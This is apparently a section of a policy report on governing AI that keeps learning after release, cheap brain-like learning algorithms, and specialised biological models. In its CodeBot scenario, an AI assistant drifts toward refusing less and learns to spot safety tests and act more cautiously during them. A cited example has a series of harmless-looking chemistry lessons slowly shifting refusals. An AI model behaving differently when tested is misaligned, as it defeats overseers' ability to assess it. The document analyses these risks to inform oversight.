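Ordinary training taught the model almost nothing. Most of the improvement came from dreaming, and the full method was only slightly better than SEAL. With the full method, the model still got more than half the questions wrong. In mathematics, the method raised the score of an open-weight model with eight billion parameters from 73.8% to 79.2% on one competition's 2024 problems, but only from 68.1% to 69.0% on its 2025 problems.

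Google publicised the method on its research blog in October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that the post mentioned no product and gave no cost for a sleep cycle, and that nobody outside the team had replicated the results. The new facts in the experiments came from documents, so the results do not show that a model can learn safely from its users' conversations.

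### How a tested model could change

Barez illustrates the problem with CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that refuses to write malware and passes its safety tests. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting such flaws. Other users, most of them with honest purposes, object when it refuses a request, so it gradually learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during tests than in ordinary use.

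A model that keeps learning after release can forget its safety training just as it can forget a language, because its refusals depend on the same weights as its other behaviour. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could speed it up. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine someone asking for a series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons that slowly shift what the model will refuse.

The best evidence for such side effects comes from models that developers and researchers trained deliberately. In one case that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. In another, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made models misbehave much more widely. These cases show that training can change behaviour nobody meant to change, but they don't show how quickly such changes would build up through ordinary use. Barez himself thinks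 continual learning at scale in frontier models is still fairly distant.

A hosted model would keep some protection, because the developer can screen requests and answers with separate classifiers that do not learn from users. These would still catch plainly harmful answers, but they might miss dangerous uses of a new ability, since developers tune them to what the model could do at release. Storing new knowledge in separate weights, as the sleep method does, might also help the model keep refusing harmful requests, but the published experiments tested languages, facts and reasoning, not refusals.

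### A thousand copies after six months

Suppose a model passes its tests and the developer supplies a copy to each of 1,000 firms, which run it on their own computers. Each copy then updates its weights every night. After six months, the copies have produced about 180,000 different sets of weights, but the testers have examined only the original set.

Each firm holds what its own copy has learned. A bank's copy has learned the bank's methods for detecting fraud, and a security company's copy has become skilled at breaking into software. The developer doesn't have the updated weights unless its contracts require firms to send them back. Many firms would refuse, because the weights now contain trade secrets.

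Most of the firms would lack the expertise to test their copies for dangerous abilities. A government institute has the expertise but would need access to 1,000 separate systems. If ten of the copies had become dangerous, a random sample of 50 would miss all ten about 60% of the time. The institute would have to test about 260 copies for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The nightly updates would also soon make its results out of date.

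The developer could issue a recall, asking every firm to go back to the original weights, but that would erase six months of useful learning along with the dangerous part, so firms would have good reason to resist. The records from which the copies had learned would also survive the recall, and a firm that kept them could use them to teach the same things to the restored model or to a different company's model. A firm that ignored the request would still have a working copy, as with any downloaded model.

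Licensing would be difficult for a similar reason. A licence normally covers a named version, but Barez notes that a continuously changing model has no natural point at which it becomes a new version. If a copy caused harm, it would also be hard to establish whether the developer's training or the firm's use was to blame.

The developer could keep all 1,000 copies on its own servers and update each one separately. It could then inspect them, shut them down or restore last week's weights, but it would still have to test 1,000 systems. Customers who do not allow the developer to store their data might object, since a model trained on that data may retain some of it.

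### Keeping track of a changing system

Barez suggests several ways for oversight to keep up with learning. Developers could log what each system learned, keep the parts that hold safety behaviour separate from the parts that change, and retest any system that had changed too much since it was tested. Regulators could monitor systems continuously instead of approving them once.

"Too far" is hard to define. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit may have brought out an ability that the small model already had. Even so, a limit on the number of changed weights would have allowed the edit, so a useful limit has to be based on behaviour or the mechanisms behind it.

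Barez hopes that researchers can identify the internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests and check after every update that those features remain. This could take much less work than repeating thousands of test questions, and might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for studying a network's internals mostly rely on the network not changing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every update. They propose putting copies through long simulated histories before release, pausing the learning at intervals to test them, and using the results to forecast how released copies will develop. The forecasts could fail if tiny differences in experience led to very different behaviour. Testing could prove this sensitivity with a single pair of diverging copies, but could not rule it out, however many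 copies were tested. Developers could make forecasting easier by limiting how much a system learns before a reset, and by having it pause or undo its learning when the forecasts become unreliable.

### When copies pool their experience

The developer could collect experience from all 1,000 firms and use it to update a single model on its own servers, rather than have each copy learn separately. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a small system that could work this way. AI agents use it through an ordinary chat interface. The system saves records of what the agents did and trains on those records repeatedly, because a real situation rarely happens twice. On the task they tested, updating the weights helped more with later situations, and caused less forgetting, than leaving the experience in the model's context.

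Pooling would again give testers a single system to examine. The developer could test each update before releasing it and could reverse a bad one for all customers at once. Customers would never hold the weights or the pooled records, which would make it easier to meet the second condition, that the developer can keep the capability while others use it.

Learning after release could also increase the developer's lead. A thousand firms using the model for six months would provide 500 firm-years of experience. A rival with ten similar customers would need 50 years to collect as much. The actual advantage would be smaller than these figures suggest, because a model usually learns less from later experience. But much of what it learned, such as which repairs to a factory's software failed and why, would not be on the internet or in any published weights. Adoption would then strengthen the developer's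 control, since more customers would provide more experience, which would improve the model and attract more customers.

Competitors could recover part of the lead by distilling the model's answers, and a thief who took the weights would get everything learned up to that day. Many customers might also refuse to pool. A drug company has little reason to let competitors benefit from its failed experiments, and if it insisted on a private copy, the problem of diverging copies would return. Pooling also spreads mistakes, since one malicious customer might influence the model everyone uses, and if a safeguard wore away, all 1,000 firms would lose it.

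If pooling did work well, one company could hold practical knowledge from every industry it served, and its decisions about access would matter much more than they did in 2026. It could also change the model between announced versions without outsiders noticing, as Search Engine Journal expects Google to do if it ever adopts the sleep method. Outside testers would then depend on the developer to tell them when there was something new to test.

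## A new kind of learning algorithm that needs little computation

Pooled experience would favour a company with many customers. A far more efficient learning algorithm could have the opposite effect. A small group that could train an extremely capable system on a few chips would not need anything that a large developer controls.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects superintelligence to arrive this way. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) has four premises:

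1. Large language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers improve them.
2. The human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, shows that another general learning algorithm exists.
3. Someone who knew that algorithm could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming GPU (graphics processing unit, a chip made for video games that also suits AI).
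4. Once the new algorithm does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will turn it into superintelligence.

He concludes that tens of thousands of actors around the world will then be able to build superintelligence.

Byrnes argues for only some of these steps. He argues that the algorithm exists and that little research separates its first success from superintelligence, though the figure of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess. He says he won't defend the claim about language models. He also calls the estimate of a single GPU a guess and refers readers to an earlier post for his reasons. He gives no calculation for the tens of thousands of actors.

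The conclusion could hold even if he is wrong about language models. If such models reached superintelligence first, an algorithm that needs less computation could still appear later and spread, although the world would have changed a great deal by then.

### The cortex as evidence

Byrnes describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The design of the whole brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that served them on the African savannah. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", which he thinks language models lack. He thinks developers compensate with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

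Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and simulations based on those theories are toy models. Byrnes takes this as a sign that an important algorithm is still undiscovered. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have invented them years earlier, but he gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. A simple idea can also be hard to find, as with mathematical proofs that look elegant only in hindsight.

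The brain proves that efficient general learning is possible, but not that language models lack the essential ingredient. One commenter on the post points out that several different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Another thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that language models lack something like the brain's other regions. In that case, human-level AI might be a language model with extra parts. Byrnes replies that AI researchers already know about the useful mechanisms in those regions. Nobody can settle this without a much better understanding of the cortex.

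### How much computation a human lifetime takes

For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. He puts most weight on one that counts signals through synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second to match the brain.

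Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. His other methods give a wide range of estimates. For instance, scaling up from artificial networks that imitate the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20. All these figures assume the right software, which Carlsmith warns could be extremely hard to create.

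These figures are also for running a system, not training one. Suppose the software learns as efficiently as a person does. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in training, so one chip would need about 80 years to do the same amount of computation, and 1,000 chips would need about a month.

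The table repeats this calculation for other estimates of the brain's computing rate. The lower cost is based on a price of about $200,000 for 3 × 10^23 FLOP, from the comments on Byrnes's post. The higher cost is based on the price in *Meek Models*, which is 15 times as high.

| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Time on one chip | Time on 1,000 chips | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
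| 10^13 | 10^22 | 9 months | 7 hours | $7,000 to $100,000 |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 8 years | 3 days | $70,000 to $1 million |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 80 years | 1 month | $700,000 to $10 million |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 8,000 years | 8 years | $70 million to $1 billion |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 80 million years | 80,000 years | $700 billion to $10 trillion |

At the lowest rate, many individuals could pay for a run. At Carlsmith's central estimate, thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups could. A rate of 10^17 would limit training to large companies and governments, and at 10^21 probably nobody could afford it. These are the costs for someone who already knows what to do, and the discoverer would also have to pay for failed attempts.

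### What the single GPU requires

Byrnes gave his reasons for the gaming GPU in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). His example, Nvidia's RTX 4090, is rated at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, which roughly matches his upper bound of 10^14 for the brain. He thinks this bound is very conservative because he favours the lower figures for synapses and signals and assumes one operation per signal.

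That would let the card run a human-level system at human speed, but the system would also learn at human speed. A lifetime at 10^14 FLOP per second comes to 10^23 FLOP, which would take the card 38 years at its full rated speed. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes suggests that training on one consumer GPU might take many months, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks, or about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. A lifetime would take 200 times as much computation at Carlsmith's central rate, and 20 times as much at Byrnes's own upper bound.

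Byrnes expects training to run at least 100 times faster than human development. He attributes this to faster processing, parallel learning and the removal of human inefficiencies. The first two shorten training but don't reduce the number of operations, so they can't help someone whose only card is already running at full speed.

The total would fall only if the software were more efficient than the brain or learned from less experience. Byrnes compares a laptop that multiplies two numbers with one that simulates every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, he thinks a program that implemented the brain's learning method directly might need about 100 times less computation than one that simulated neurons. He admits he gives no justification for this factor. If the factor is right and brings the rate down to 10^12 FLOP per second, a lifetime takes 10^21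 FLOP and the card could finish in under five months.

Memory is another difficulty. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read 100 times a second. He later raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, more than the card's own memory can hold, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He also accepts that a system needs much more storage while learning than its finished knowledge takes up. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it requires. Byrnes disagrees, but Cannell's view made him slightly less confident.

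The card's rated speed may also be misleading. A comment under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that the card reaches this speed only when multiplying dense tables of numbers, whereas signals in the brain are sparse. A program that closely copied the brain would presumably run more slowly.

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one such gaming computer could run a human-level system at human speed about three years after the method became widely known. That estimate doesn't cover training or the first version anyone builds. He worries most that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with far more computation.

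The single-GPU estimate therefore holds only if several uncertain assumptions all favour small computers. But Byrnes's warning about governance doesn't depend on it. Even 10^24 FLOP is only a twentieth of the 2 × 10^25 he cites for GPT-4, and a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Thousands of groups could afford the training if they had an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person.

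### The work that evolution did first

One objection to the lifetime estimate is that a newborn brain already contains the results of evolution. If those results were equivalent to a million lifetimes of training, and developers had to repeat all of that training, the total would be 10^30 FLOP, or 50,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

Byrnes thinks evolution mostly supplied a learning algorithm with suitable settings and connections, and that a small team could find these by trial and error. He notes that people have designed every large-scale learning algorithm in AI through research, not by blind search. This is a good reason to reject the 10^30 FLOP figure. But it doesn't show that the algorithm will be easy to find, because researchers would still have to work out what evolution supplied, and nobody knows how much work that would take. Byrnes himself says the new approach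 will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

Another commenter points out that children need years of teaching from adults. Byrnes answers that able, curious people can teach themselves almost anything with a library or the internet. He also cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without growing up with a grammatical language. He guesses that internet access and existing simulated environments would be enough to train a very capable system, though not a safe one.

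### Would weaker versions come first?

Byrnes thinks the new algorithm could go from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, or even in a single training run, because it would learn differently from language models. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks existing human knowledge limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. By the time it understood enough to impress anyone, it would have overcome most of the obstacles. Developers could then make it larger and faster, or run many copies that shared what they learned.

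The main counterargument, which Byrnes associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that speed, size and copying can also make up for weaknesses before a system reaches human level. An inefficient early version could become useful on a large computer long before anyone had an efficient one. People would have warning before the efficient version arrived, and the economy would already be changing by then.

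Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, develops this argument in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to combine an early version of the algorithm with language models or train it partly by imitation, so that its abilities add to existing progress. He thinks someone would use a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. AlphaZero's history also suggests a less sudden change. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled human level to far beyond the best players takes 30 to 300 times more computation.

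Another commenter argues that evolution keeps a change only if it helps immediately, so if the brain depends on, say, 20 innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared. The commenter concludes that AI with only some of them should be useful too. Byrnes replies that a partial version may work without doing anything that language models can't already do. He also sees no remaining obstacle that would hold a system back for hundreds of person-years after it had become impressive.

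His reply is stronger in 2026 than when he made it, because language models have improved enough that an early version of a new algorithm could be quite capable and still attract little attention. But the reply doesn't explain why developers couldn't combine the new algorithm with a language model. Byrnes expects imitation to hinder a brain-like learner, while Greenblatt thinks developers could find some way to use it, and neither has an experiment that settles the question.

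Assuming other groups aren't deliberately holding back, Greenblatt puts the chance at about 3% that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. Byrnes's scenario allows up to two years for this transition, so the 3% is not an estimate of how likely he is to be right. Greenblatt also gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress.

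### Why existing laboratories might take over a new approach

Scott Alexander, a writer on AI and psychiatry, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even people who think language models are a dead end should expect rapid progress. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally important discovery, and sixteen for one as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

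In the usual form of the law, the chance of waiting at least *x* more years after *t* years is *t*/(*t* + *x*). The wait therefore has a 25% chance of ending within *t*/3 years, which is about three years for a discovery like the transformer and five for one like deep learning. This calculation is very rough, since it uses one past wait for each kind of discovery. A breakthrough as important as the transformer also might not lead to general intelligence.

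Alexander's point about scaling is stronger. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks companies spent most of that time building up to larger models. The large data centres now exist, so if language models stopped improving, the leading laboratories could try the alternatives they already knew about and quickly give the best one enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

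This makes it likely that today's leaders would have the most capable version of a new algorithm. Their lead wouldn't prevent smaller groups from having a dangerous version, just as it wouldn't with ordinary falls in training costs. Byrnes thinks a system as able as the mathematician John von Neumann could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic, whether or not a better system existed.

The laboratories might not make the discovery themselves. Alexander expects them to avoid risky alternatives as long as scaling language models works. Byrnes thinks a university group or a start-up could find the algorithm and develop it on whatever computers it had. If that group published its method, the laboratories and everyone else could scale it up at once.

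### Language models after the results of 2026

In June 2025, Byrnes wrote that it would probably become clear "quite soon" whether language models would scale to superintelligence. The results of 2026 have made his position harder to defend but have not refuted it.

The change is clearest in mathematics. In 2025, one commenter on his post complained that OpenAI's o3 gave him a false proof at least 95% of the time when he asked it to prove something difficult. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the other results could contain errors. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are also hard to explain as repetition of human text, because the test uses unfamiliar environments.

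Byrnes wrote that language models got their power almost entirely from imitation. When a commenter asked about trial-and-error training on problems with checkable answers, he said his argument would still work if that claim covered only models up to 2024. Developers have since put much more computation into such training. If it can take models beyond what people already know, the ceiling Byrnes describes may not limit them.

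The evidence is weaker for long, open-ended projects. Byrnes says language models can't, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. Another commenter objected that almost no people can do this either. Byrnes replied that he meant it as an example of what AI still lacks, not a definition of general intelligence.

Research is a fairer test, and the results are mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern for well-defined tasks lasting a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene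 in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the intern completed successfully.

These results suggest that language models could transform research even if Byrnes is right that they can't become superintelligent. They might also help someone find the algorithm he thinks is missing. Byrnes expects them to be only useful tools in that search, like earlier programming software, but that is harder to believe of systems that can prove new theorems. Greenblatt also distinguishes transformation from superintelligence. He thought it about 65% likely that scaling language models would fully automate AI research, assuming such automation came before 2035, but only about 30% likely that scaling would produce superintelligence. He called these views uncertain.

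### What the builders of alternatives have shown

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and former chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known researcher working on an alternative to language models. He still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He prefers a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

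A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including details that don't matter, such as the exact movement of leaves. A JEPA model turns its input into an abstract description and predicts the description of what is missing or comes next. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that the model can represent several possible futures without generating images of any of them. A robot could use such predictions to compare the likely results of different actions before choosing one.

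The results so far mostly concern vision and physical planning. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of these models, researchers have found that much of JEPA's success in planning comes from predicting abstract descriptions instead of pixels and from taking the robot's actions into account. The survey also covers a version that can express uncertainty about the future, but researchers have studied it only in theory and in toy experiments. Other researchers are still trying to make training reliable, and *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a JEPA that learns stably from raw pixels.

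This is good evidence that another way of learning can work for some tasks, but not evidence of general intelligence, or that training such a system would take little computation. JEPA is also a form of deep learning, so existing laboratories could scale it up fairly easily. Such modest results are consistent with Byrnes's forecast, since he expects the decisive algorithm to look like a niche research topic until shortly before it becomes dangerous. But they don't support his forecast, because most niche topics never become anything more.

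### What controlling access could achieve

If the algorithm were public and needed little computation, developers could achieve very little by controlling access. A group that one company turned away could train its own system, and no company could withdraw it. Even at Carlsmith's central estimate, too many groups could train a system for governments to negotiate with each one. Cloud companies could still check customers who rented 1,000 chips, but not people who trained on gaming computers at home.

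Governments would have to act before publication, when the research might look harmless. Byrnes considers it hopeless to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish their results. He points to the failed US export restrictions on encryption, which courts also found unconstitutional.

If the algorithm needed little computation but was secret, its discoverer could run the system on its own servers and vet customers much as Anthropic does. This would work until someone leaked the method, stole it or discovered it independently, and rivals would learn from a successful product that the method existed. Byrnes thinks a group far ahead of its rivals could use its lead to test the system carefully, but would gain months at best. Secrecy would also keep outside experts from checking the work.

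However, vetting customers might come too late to matter. A group that needed few chips would be under little pressure to raise money by selling access, and its engineers might prefer to keep improving the system. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to appear before anyone has released the new kind of AI or even used it much internally.

Access control would remain most useful if the new algorithm still needed a lot of computation. A 10^26 FLOP run would cost $70 million to $1 billion, according to the table, so governments could still identify most developers. Those developers could host the system and refuse customers, although they would need new safety tests and safeguards, especially if the system kept learning after release.

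That situation might not last. Greenblatt expects the first useful version to need a large cluster and later versions to need much less. Training costs could fall much faster than they do for current models while researchers are still finding the new algorithm's obvious inefficiencies. The first developers could prepare defences until training became cheap, provided they kept the weights and the improved methods from spreading.

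## Small specialised models with dangerous abilities

A developer can build a powerful model cheaply, without a new learning algorithm, if the model has to be good at only one thing. A specialised model may be very good at designing proteins but unable to write software, summarise contracts or discuss chemistry, all of which a frontier language model can do. Watson points out in *Beyond Compute* that tools for biological design or cyberattacks don't need broad reasoning abilities.

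Biology is the clearest case. Universities build most of the specialised biological models and often publish them, so nobody can vet the users.

### What biological models take in and put out

Most biological models work with sequences and structures instead of sentences. Some predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Others propose molecules that would bind to a target, such as a protein involved in a disease. A third group predicts the effects of changes to genetic sequences.

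These abilities are dual-use in the ordinary sense. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which variants would do well and speed up vaccine development. But Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that a tool that predicts how easily a virus spreads could also help someone design a harmful variant.

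Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models, but it cannot answer a question in English. It reads up to a million letters of DNA and estimates how likely each possible next letter is, so it can write new sequences and score existing ones. A mutation that makes a sequence look much less like anything in nature is probably harmful. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant et al.) reports that, without being trained for the task, the model could predict which variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, were harmful.

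| | Evo 2 | A frontier language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 40 billion, with a smaller version of 7 billion | More, though developers rarely publish the number |
| Training compute | About 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Roughly 100 times as much |
| Training data | 9.3 trillion letters of DNA | About 15 trillion tokens of text by Caputo's 2025 figure |
| Developer | The Arc Institute, with Stanford, NVIDIA and others | A large AI company |
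| Release | Weights, code and training data all public | Usually hosted, with safeguards |

The compute figure for Evo 2 is an estimate based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run in the high millions of dollars, so Evo 2 was expensive by academic standards, but most biological models are far smaller.

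The Evo 2 team left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, out of the model's training data. NVIDIA lists this omission as a safety feature, and Brixi and colleagues confirmed that the model handled such viruses badly. But *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers partly restored the missing ability by training the published model further. The omission would probably have been a better safeguard if the team had offered the model only as a hosted service, but publication let any laboratory use, check and improve the team's work.

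### Wider access and worse harm

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes the dangers of language models from those of biological design tools. Language models could enable more people to cause harm by explaining things to non-experts and helping them when experiments go wrong. Sandbrink thinks such help might have mattered to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s.

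Design tools could instead increase the worst possible harm. Skilled users might produce pathogens more dangerous than any found in nature. The tools might also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more attractive to states. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops.

If the distinction holds, the two kinds of model need different controls. It makes sense for a language model to refuse certain requests from everyone, because its developer has to worry about a vast number of unskilled users. Developers of design tools have to worry about a few experts, so who the user is matters more. Sandbrink called many of these risks speculative and expected the distinction to weaken as language models made design tools easier to use.

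Language-model agents have begun to choose and operate specialised biological tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reports tests of agents built on seven leading language models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performed a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could operate two specialised tools, though few did so consistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working unsupervised. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help, so even an expert might not know how to get good results from them.

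Other tests show more ability. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave agents computational tasks that used to require experienced biologists. SecureBio reports in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that the best models matched or beat biologists with PhDs on well-documented procedures, but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that AI helps substantially with computational biology but does not yet help novices much with laboratory work.

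*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, concludes that agents combined with biological tools could both widen access and increase the worst possible harm. Sandbrink's distinction therefore still describes two dangers, but they no longer correspond to separate kinds of model.

This gives language model developers some influence over tools they don't own. An agent's developer can stop a novice who needs the agent to run a published design tool, and in RAND's tests the closed models often refused tasks involving viral proteins. This protection doesn't stop an expert who can run the tool unaided, and it weakens as open-weight agents improve.

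### How many biological models have safeguards

In 2025, Epoch AI published Villalobos and Atanasov's survey of more than 360 biological models, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*. They reported that fewer than 3% of the models had any safeguards, such as filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals or access controls. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

Epoch AI's newer survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including general language models that can do biology. It found documented safeguards in 3.2% of them. The rate was 95% among frontier language models and 1.4% among the rest.

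A biological model without safeguards isn't necessarily dangerous. Carter and Butchello note that many such tools add little to biosecurity risk, so their developers have no particular reason to restrict them. Epoch AI's survey may also have missed some safeguards, because it used a language model to extract most of the information from research papers. Staff checked every reported safeguard by hand, but they may not have caught those the language model overlooked. On the other hand, the survey counted safeguards without judging whether they worked.

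About 58% of the models in the survey come with public code for running them, 46% with public training data and 23% with public weights. Only 3.8% are available solely through a hosted interface. Withholding the weights may not prevent access to a small model, because someone with the training code and data can produce an equivalent one if they can afford the computation. One released model can also be the starting point for many others. About a fifth of the models in the survey were built from an existing model, and 58 of them used the same one, a protein model called ESM-2.

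### Why rules for large developers miss them

Training compute is a rough guide to a general model's ability, but a much poorer guide to a biological model's. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than computation does. The biological models whose training compute it could estimate used between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP. One data-centre chip, at the speed assumed earlier, would perform 10^17 FLOP in about four minutes.

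Even Evo 2 used less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which applies only to general-purpose models anyway. Executive Order 14110 tried to address this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded it. But a threshold low enough to catch the smallest models would also cover a huge number of harmless ones, and ordinary laboratories could hardly be expected to report every model they train in an afternoon.

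Rules that apply to large AI companies, whatever models they build, would also miss most of the field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Such rules might cover a larger share of the best models, since companies are much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI considers notable. Nobody outside the drug industry knows much about the models it keeps for itself.

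### Restricting the most dangerous data

If data is the scarce input, governments could control some of it before anyone trains a model. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological tools will keep depending on large datasets, because scientists don't know the underlying rules well enough to do without the data.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Higher levels cover data that could teach a model more about what makes viruses dangerous, and the highest covers data on changes that could make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would send their code to a secure facility and receive only results that had been checked. The facility would also keep the weights of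 any model trained on the most hazardous data, which would amount to structured access for biology.

This approach could make it safer to publish models, because outsiders would lack the data to restore a missing ability. But it mainly suits new data. Much existing data is already online, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which of it is risky. The levels also rest on the assumption that a model needs closely related data to acquire a dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that they would have to revise the scheme if models could generalise well from more ordinary data.

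Restrictions could also slow research when it is most urgent. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but this would help only if officials acted quickly.

### Vetting the users of biological tools

Carter and Butchello would let anyone download tools in the lowest of four risk levels and require users of higher-risk tools to show that they are legitimate. The requirements would be looser for hosted tools than for downloadable ones. Google DeepMind already makes this distinction with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

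Filtering requests is harder in biology than in conversation. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do, so a filter can't reliably tell a dangerous design from a harmless one. They propose verifying users instead, as banks do to prevent money laundering. OpenAI similarly vets applicants for GPT-Rosalind.

A university group may lack the staff to check applicants and the money to run a service for years. Carter and Butchello therefore want research funders to provide cheap hosting for developers who manage access properly. This could work well for new tools, but it can't withdraw tools that are already public. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that agents may be able to recreate parts of a restricted tool from published papers, data and code.

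### Screening DNA orders

A biological design is harmless until someone makes it. Sandbrink therefore considers screening at DNA synthesis companies especially effective. Screening also works regardless of which model produced the design. A company compares each order with known pathogens and toxins, and if it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer before deciding whether to fill the order.

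Gammack, an industry executive, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening by DNA suppliers is still largely voluntary in the United States, and that companies that skip it can take orders away from those that do it. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The requirement would cost the AI companies little, but some DNA suppliers want it too.

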